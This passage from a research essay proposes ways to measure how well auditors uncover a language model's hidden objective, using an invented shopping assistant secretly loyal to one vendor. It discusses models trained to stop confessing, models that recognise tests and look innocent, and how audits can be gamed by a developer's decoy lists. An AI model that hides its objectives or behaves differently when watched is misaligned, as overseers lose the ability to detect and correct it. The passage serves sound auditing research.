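Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, keep a category for unknown hypotheses but represent it with a set of possible probabilities instead of a single number. Proposing a new hypothesis splits this category into that hypothesis and a new remainder, and leaves the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities unchanged. If the auditor later thought of A, then A would take its probability from the unknown category, and B would remain twice as probable as C. The auditor could then work out how well A explains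 the replies already collected, which was impossible while A was only part of the unknown category.

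## A procedure for measuring and reporting concealment

Entropy misleads when an auditor is confident and wrong, success rates mislead when the list is short, and neither indicates when the true objective is missing from the list. Because the measures fail in different circumstances, an audit that reports several of them is harder to misread. Wagner and Eckhoff similarly argue that no metric measures privacy directly, so a privacy study should use several kinds of metric and report the worst case as well as the average.

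The procedure proposed below applies that advice to AI audits. Nobody appears to have carried out all of it. It requires a test model whose true objective the researchers know.

1. Fix the candidates, their level of detail and their harm classes.
2. Find out how well a blind guesser does.
3. Run the audit and record a probability for every candidate.
4. Report the leakage on the true objective.
5. Report how often the best guess and a shortlist are right, for lists of different lengths.
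6. Report the probability on the right class of harm.
7. Report the true objective's nearest rival.
8. Report results for models with no hidden objective and for lists without the true one.

The shopping assistant illustrates each step, with invented figures.

### Before the audit

Researchers should write the list of candidates, and the rule that produced it, before anyone reads a transcript. For the shopping assistant, the rule might be that each candidate names one beneficiary or one behaviour, that beneficiaries are companies rather than product lines, and that the same person writes all eight descriptions. Two candidates belong to the same harm class if the developer would respond to them in the same way. The three kinds of commercial steering (A, B and C) therefore form one class, and each of the other five candidates has its own. Publishing all this in advance prevents anyone from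 splitting or merging candidates once the results are in.

Ideally, the researchers would then pick the true objective at random from the finished list. In this example, they already had an assistant loyal to V and wrote the decoys around it, so they need to test the list on blind guessers.

Suppose 200 people who know everything the auditor knows, except what comes from the model, read the list and assign each candidate a probability. On average, they give A a probability of 1/4. The auditor should also assign probabilities before getting access to the model. If the auditor had already given A a probability of 1/2, the auditor would have learned nothing from the model, but comparing the auditor's later probabilities with the panel's would suggest otherwise. In this example, the auditor's initial probabilities match the panel's averages.

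### What the auditor learned

After the audit, the auditor gives every candidate a probability, with a minimum such as 0.1% to avoid infinite scores. Wagner and Eckhoff recommend that privacy studies describe the attacker in detail, including prior knowledge, resources, and whether the attacker only watches or can also intervene. The audit record should likewise describe the auditor, listing the tools, the level of access, the number of conversations and any hints.

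| Candidate | Blind guessers | Auditor | Evidence for A over this candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, favour vendor V (true) | 1/4 | 1/2 | – |
| B, favour V's parent group | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 bits |
| C, steer towards dearer products | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1 bit |
| D, lengthen conversations | 1/8 | 1/16 | 2 bits |
| E, flatter the user | 1/8 | 1/64 | 4 bits |
| F, favour a political party | 1/16 | 1/64 | 3 bits |
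| G, weaken the code it writes | 1/16 | 1/64 | 3 bits |
| H, discourage rival assistants | 1/8 | 1/64 | 4 bits |

The leakage on the true objective is

leakage = log2(auditor's probability for it) − log2(blind guessers' probability for it).

For A this is log2(1/2) − log2(1/4) = 1 bit, so access to the model doubled the probability of the right answer. If the researchers had skipped the blind guessers and assumed all eight candidates were equally likely at first, they would have reported 2 bits.

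*Belief in Information Flow*, by Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, introduced the formula to measure how much a computer program reveals to an attacker with mistaken beliefs. In its example, a password is A, B or C, and an attacker is 98% sure that it is A. When the program rejects A, the attacker thinks B and C equally likely. The entropy of the attacker's beliefs rises from 0.16 bits to 1 bit, as though the attacker had lost information. But the password is C, and the probability the attacker gives it has risen from 1% to 50%. By the formula above, the attacker has gained 5.6 bits.

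Leakage can also be negative. Clarkson and colleagues describe a program that reports a secret bit correctly 99% of the time and otherwise reports the opposite. An attacker who starts with even odds and receives the wrong report then assigns the truth a probability of only 1%. The leakage is −5.6 bits, even though the attacker has become more certain. If the shopping assistant convinced its auditor that it was pursuing flattery, and A's probability fell to 1%, the leakage would be −4.6 bits. A negative figure for one model could be bad luck, but a negative average over many models would suggest that they mislead their auditors.

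Hussein (2012), in *Refining a Quantitative Information Flow Metric*, objects that a password that takes 1.6 bits to store cannot sensibly leak 5.6 bits. His alternative adds 1 to each probability before taking the logarithm, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. But it scores a rise from 1% to 2% as 0.01 and a rise from 50% to 100% as 0.42, although both double the chance of being right. The original formula suits audits better, provided that researchers also report the maximum possible leak, −log2 of the blind guessers' probability. Here the maximum is 2 bits, and the auditor obtained 1.

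The last column of the table shows where the one bit came from. It divides the auditor's odds of A against each rival by the blind guessers' odds, and takes the logarithm. The auditor learned a lot about flattery but nothing about the choice between V and its parent group, since the blind guessers and the auditor both thought A twice as likely as B.

### Success on lists of different lengths

An auditor's best guess about a single model is either right or wrong, so measuring a success rate requires many models. Researchers should report how often the auditor's first choice is correct and how often the true objective is among the first w choices, where w is the number of candidates the developer could investigate. *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (2020) treats the second measure as a gain function that gives full credit if the secret is anywhere in a set of guesses. It also estimates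 an attacker's success from samples, without a full description of the system.

Both rates depend on the length of the list, so researchers should report each as a curve across list lengths. If they have a full ranking, they can calculate the curves without repeating the audit. Suppose a second model's true objective is D, and its auditor returns the same probabilities as before, so A, B and C all rank above D. The researchers then draw shorter lists at random, always keeping D.

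| Candidates on the list | Best guess right | Right within three guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 100% |
| 4 | 11% | 97% |
| 6 | 0% | 71% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% |

Averaging these figures over all the models gives the two curves, and the blind guessers' rankings give another pair for comparison. *Re-identification of Individuals in Genomic Datasets Using Public Face Images* (2021) similarly plots how often an attacker can match a photograph to a DNA sequence, with one guess and with five, against the size of the population. In an audit, the shortcut assumes that the auditor's relative opinion of two candidates doesn't depend on what else is on the list. Researchers can check this by giving some auditors a short list from the start.

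Results from biometrics make it tempting to extend the curve to longer lists. *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (2019) reports that the success of the best guess falls linearly with the logarithm of the number of people, while the ability to tell a true match from a false one stays stable. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites a similar result for face recognition with 1,000 to 64,000 people and explains that larger collections are more likely to contain a close lookalike.

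However, *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) found that straight lines and other simple rules can be far off when predicting success in larger groups. Suppose a technique identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000. A straight line predicts 61% for 10,000 people, while the paper's model predicts 21%. The model has two parameters, one for the average information that an attacker has about a person and one for how unevenly people are spread among groups that look alike. Across 476 curves, its typical error was about five percentage points when predicting success in a group ten times larger.

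Nobody seems to have tested the model on objectives. It assumes that each new person comes from the same population as the earlier ones, but people who list objectives usually start with the obvious ones and then have to look for stranger ones. An audit report should therefore show the curve only for the list lengths the auditors measured, and mark any estimate for longer lists as a guess.

### Harms, rivals and missing answers

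The auditor gives commercial steering a probability of 7/8, while the blind guessers give it 1/2. The leakage on the class of harm is therefore 0.8 bits. This is slightly less than the leakage on the exact objective, although the developer would now know fairly well what to fix.

The models' behaviour, rather than the auditor's opinion, determines which rival is nearest. Here the nearest rival is B, at a distance of 0.10 for one reply and 0.76 for 100 replies. The nearest rival with a different harm is G, at a distance of 0.20 for one reply.

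Comparing these distances with the auditor's probabilities can expose a weak auditor. Replies name V 30% of the time under A and 20% under B, so each independent reply contains an average of 0.3 × log2(0.3/0.2) + 0.7 × log2(0.7/0.8) = 0.04 bits of evidence for A over B. A hundred replies contain about 4 bits, enough to turn the blind guessers' odds of 2 to 1 into roughly 33 to 1. The auditor's odds were still 2 to 1. That would be reasonable after only five replies, but an auditor who had read a hundred would have missed most of the available evidence.

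The probabilities in the table assume that one of the eight candidates is right. The auditor should also say how likely that is, and have separate answers for "not on this list", "no hidden objective" and "I cannot tell". Suppose the auditor examines 20 assistants loyal to V and 20 ordinary ones, and names A for 12 of the loyal assistants and 3 of the ordinary ones. A verdict of A then quadruples the odds that an assistant is loyal to V rather than ordinary. The false-alarm rate is 15%, but with only 20 ordinary assistants its 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 38%.

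In 20 more audits of loyal assistants, the researchers replace A on the list with another decoy. If the auditor answers "not on this list" six times and names B eleven times, a verdict of B in a real audit may mean only that the objective resembles B.

### Why an objective stays anonymous

An auditor may fail to identify a model's objective because the model hides it, because it seldom affects what the model does, or because the auditor is weak. Only the first is concealment, so each explanation needs its own control.

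The control for testing whether a model hides its objective is the same model before it was trained against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues make this comparison in their confession rates for AuditBench and again with their public copy of the 2025 auditing-game model. They ran 100 automated interrogations of the copy at each stage of training. Before the training against confession, the interrogator could get the model to talk about its objective. Afterwards it almost never could, even when it was given the secret or could write the start of the model's answers. The model still exploited the biases as often as before, so a weaker objective doesn't explain the drop in confessions.

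Confessions are only one kind of evidence, however. After the same training, an internal feature of the public copy still became active where the model exploited a bias. The researchers don't know whether this would have led an auditor to the objective, but it is a reason to compare whole audits and not just confessions. Concealment can then be defined as the leakage before the training minus the leakage after it. If both audits use the same list, the blind guessers' probability cancels out:

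concealment = log2(auditor's probability before / auditor's probability after).

Suppose the auditor assigns A a probability of 90% after examining the earlier version of the assistant and 50% after examining the final one. The concealment is log2(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits. The comparison is fair only if the assistant favours V equally often in both versions. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues mixed 1,000 demonstrations of the behaviour into the training against confession so that the models would keep the behaviour. In the 2025 game, by contrast, the model exploited the untrained biases more often after the last phase, which could have made its objective easier to find and the concealment look smaller.

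A control tests whether the objective shows by telling an auditor the objective, so that the auditor only has to verify it. AuditBench includes a version of this test, in which an AI judge received the true behaviour and the output of one auditing tool, then decided whether the output would point an investigator towards that behaviour.

The informed auditor should begin with the transcripts that the first auditor collected. If they contain clear evidence of the objective, the first auditor overlooked it. If they don't, the informed auditor should try to create situations that would reveal the objective. An objective that affects one conversation in 200 will be absent from a random sample of 100 conversations 61% of the time, even if the model does nothing to hide it.

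AuditBench's model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers shows the difference. The chat-only agent rarely identified this behaviour because its conversations lacked the right kind of user. When another tool made the model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

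An informed auditor may also find what they expect to find. To check for this, the same auditor should try to verify A in an ordinary assistant and a false candidate, such as F, in the loyal one.

**Is the auditor weak?** Wagner and Eckhoff warn that a weak attacker makes privacy look better than it is, and that two systems are comparable only if they face the same attacker. Repeating the test with a stronger or better-equipped auditor checks for this problem. In AuditBench, the chat-only agent found one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's internal activity in words, the agent found it in 14 of 16, so the evidence was available to a better-equipped auditor.

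Giving an auditor more tools doesn't always make it stronger. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent summaries of conversations collected by Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target only about a third as often, and half of them used their questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Researchers therefore have to show that the second auditor is stronger, for example by testing both on other models. If it is, measured concealment should fall. *Evaluating the Strength of Genomic Privacy Metrics* (2016) requires the same of privacy measures, because a measure that doesn't fall as the attacker gets stronger can make weak protection look strong.

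The next table combines two controls by letting both auditors examine both versions of the assistant.

| | Probability of A before training against confession | Probability of A after | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original auditor | 90% | 50% | 0.85 bits |
| Stronger auditor | 95% | 70% | 0.44 bits |

About half of the apparent concealment disappears when the auditor improves, so any concealment figure has to be reported with a description of the auditor. A very weak auditor can instead make concealment look too low, because someone who learns nothing from either version will measure zero concealment, however well the final model hides its objective.

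AuditBench's results suggest that the tool can matter as much as the auditor. Among models trained on documents, the agent with the text-continuation tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the milder training against confession and in 82.6% after the stronger training. The stronger training hid objectives from this tool much better among models trained on conversations, where it removed most of the tool's advantage over plain chat.

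### What the procedure catches

The following table applies the procedure to the failures described in earlier sections, using the shopping assistant again.

| Problem | Effect in the example | Number that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Absurd decoys | Eight new candidates double the list to 16 | Blind guess: A keeps its 1/4, so leakage stays at 1 bit |
| Splitting A into ten product lines | The best guess becomes B | Harm class: still 7/8 |
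| A long tail of a million decoys | Entropy rises to 11 bits | Best guess and leakage: unchanged |
| A true objective that stands out | The auditor gives A 95%, an apparent triumph | Blind guess: at 90%, it leaves a leakage of 0.08 bits |
| Repeated audits | A second audit raises A from 1/2 to 7/8 | Full probabilities: leakage totals 1.8 bits |
| A missing candidate | The auditor names B | Trials without the true objective |
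| Two objectives with identical behaviour | The auditor can't separate them | Nearest rival, if both are on the list |
| A clue in the list that no guesser notices | Leakage looks too high | None |
| A model that recognises every test | All versions and controls look innocent | None |
| A real objective that nobody has imagined | The auditor names something else or nothing | None |

Absurd decoys can still distort the success curves, because an auditor who easily dismisses eight of them will seem to cope well with a longer list. Before drawing the curves, researchers should leave out candidates that the blind guessers never take seriously.

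Splitting A into ten variants leaves the leakage at 1 bit if the blind guessers and the auditor both divide A's probability equally among them. People may not do this, because a list with ten entries about V could make V look more suspicious. The probability of the harm class is a safer check, and the researchers should ask the guessers for it directly.

Clarkson and colleagues prove that leakage adds up across repeated audits when each audit's leakage is measured from the beliefs the previous one produced. The first audit contributed 1 bit and the second 0.8. If the second auditor had started from the blind guessers' probabilities instead, adding the two figures would count any shared evidence twice.

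### A list chosen to flatter

A developer publishing such a report may choose the list that makes its model or its auditors look best. It could surround A with implausible decoys to make the auditors look good, but the blind guessers would expose this. It could also add near-copies of A to make a test model look well hidden, but the harm class and the nearest rival would reveal this.

More subtly, the developer could pass the blind test by picking decoys that sound as believable as A but lead to very different behaviour, such as favouring a political party or weakening code. The auditor would then identify A easily, and the measured leakage would be high. Only the distance from A to its nearest rival would indicate the problem, because it would be 0.20 or more for one reply, compared with 0.10 when B is on the list.

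No reported number is enough to make a list trustworthy if whoever wrote it has a stake in the result. An outside group could write a long list of objectives for many developers to use, and draw both the true objective and the decoys from it at random. A developer could still influence the rule for what counts as one objective, but only before it knew which objective its own model would receive.

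### Planted objectives and real ones

Results on planted objectives may not apply to objectives that arise during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that all their models learned their behaviour through narrow, explicit training. Other researchers have found that such training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity, so planted objectives may be easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely.

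The same planted objective can be harder to find in one model than in another. When Marks and colleagues had their model write users' messages, 1.2% of the samples revealed information about the biases, and when they had it continue a text about "the assistant", 11.4% did. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a public copy on the same documents but with a different base model and training method, and both techniques almost always failed to reveal the biases. A concealment figure therefore applies only to a particular model and training method, and results for one planted objective are a poor guide even to other planted objectives. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing audit tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which of them future models will resemble.

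The true answer is unknown for a real objective, so nobody can calculate the leakage. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) separates the belief that guides an attacker's guess from the baseline that scores the guess. The baseline can be the best knowledge available instead of the truth, which may reduce this problem.

In their example, a company answers a yes-or-no question about a medical database but gives the wrong answer a third of the time. The true answer is no, but the company happens to answer yes, so an attacker is 67% sure of yes. The company then adds a second step, which changes a yes to no half the time. In this case it changes the yes to no, and a second attacker, who sees only the final answer, is 56% sure of no. The second attacker is right and the first is wrong, even though the second attacker's lower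 confidence looks like better privacy.

In the same way, researchers could score an auditor who only questions a commercial model by comparing the auditor's conclusions with those of a team that has the model's weights and training data. The score would measure how far the auditor falls short of the team. If the model has misled both, the auditor will score well despite being wrong about the model's objective.

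Researchers can also use known behaviours that nobody planted, such as the apparent distress of Google's Gemma that Kane and colleagues studied. An auditor who has never heard of the behaviour could try to pick it from a list. Researchers would have no version of the model from before training against confession, so this would test leakage and the auditor but not concealment.

### The cost of a single number

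Eight results are harder to use than one, especially for someone deciding whether to release a model. Some evidence suggests that combined scores can work. *Using Metrics Suites to Improve the Measurement of Privacy in Graphs* (2019) merged several privacy measures into one weighted score and checked whether it ranked six levels of strength correctly. The best combinations did so in 89% of scenarios and were more consistent than individual measures.

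That study tested whether a score can rank, but a release decision requires more than that. Wagner and Eckhoff doubt that a combination of different measures always has a meaningful interpretation. If the shopping assistant's score worsened from one version to the next, a reader couldn't tell whether the model had become better at hiding its objective, the auditor had become worse, or someone had changed the list, though each would call for a different response.

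If a report must lead with a single number, concealment against the strongest available auditor is the best choice, because it comes closest to measuring what the model itself does. But it doesn't show how likely the auditor finally thought the true objective was. An auditor whose probability for A falls from 90% to 50% and one whose probability falls from 9% to 5% both measure 0.85 bits of concealment. The first still has an even chance of naming the right vendor, while the second hardly suspected V even when the model was cooperating. The number also leaves out the kind of harm, the false alarms on ordinary models and the chance that the list lacks the true objective. At a minimum, the report should also give the auditor's final probability for the true objective and the false-alarm rate alongside this number.
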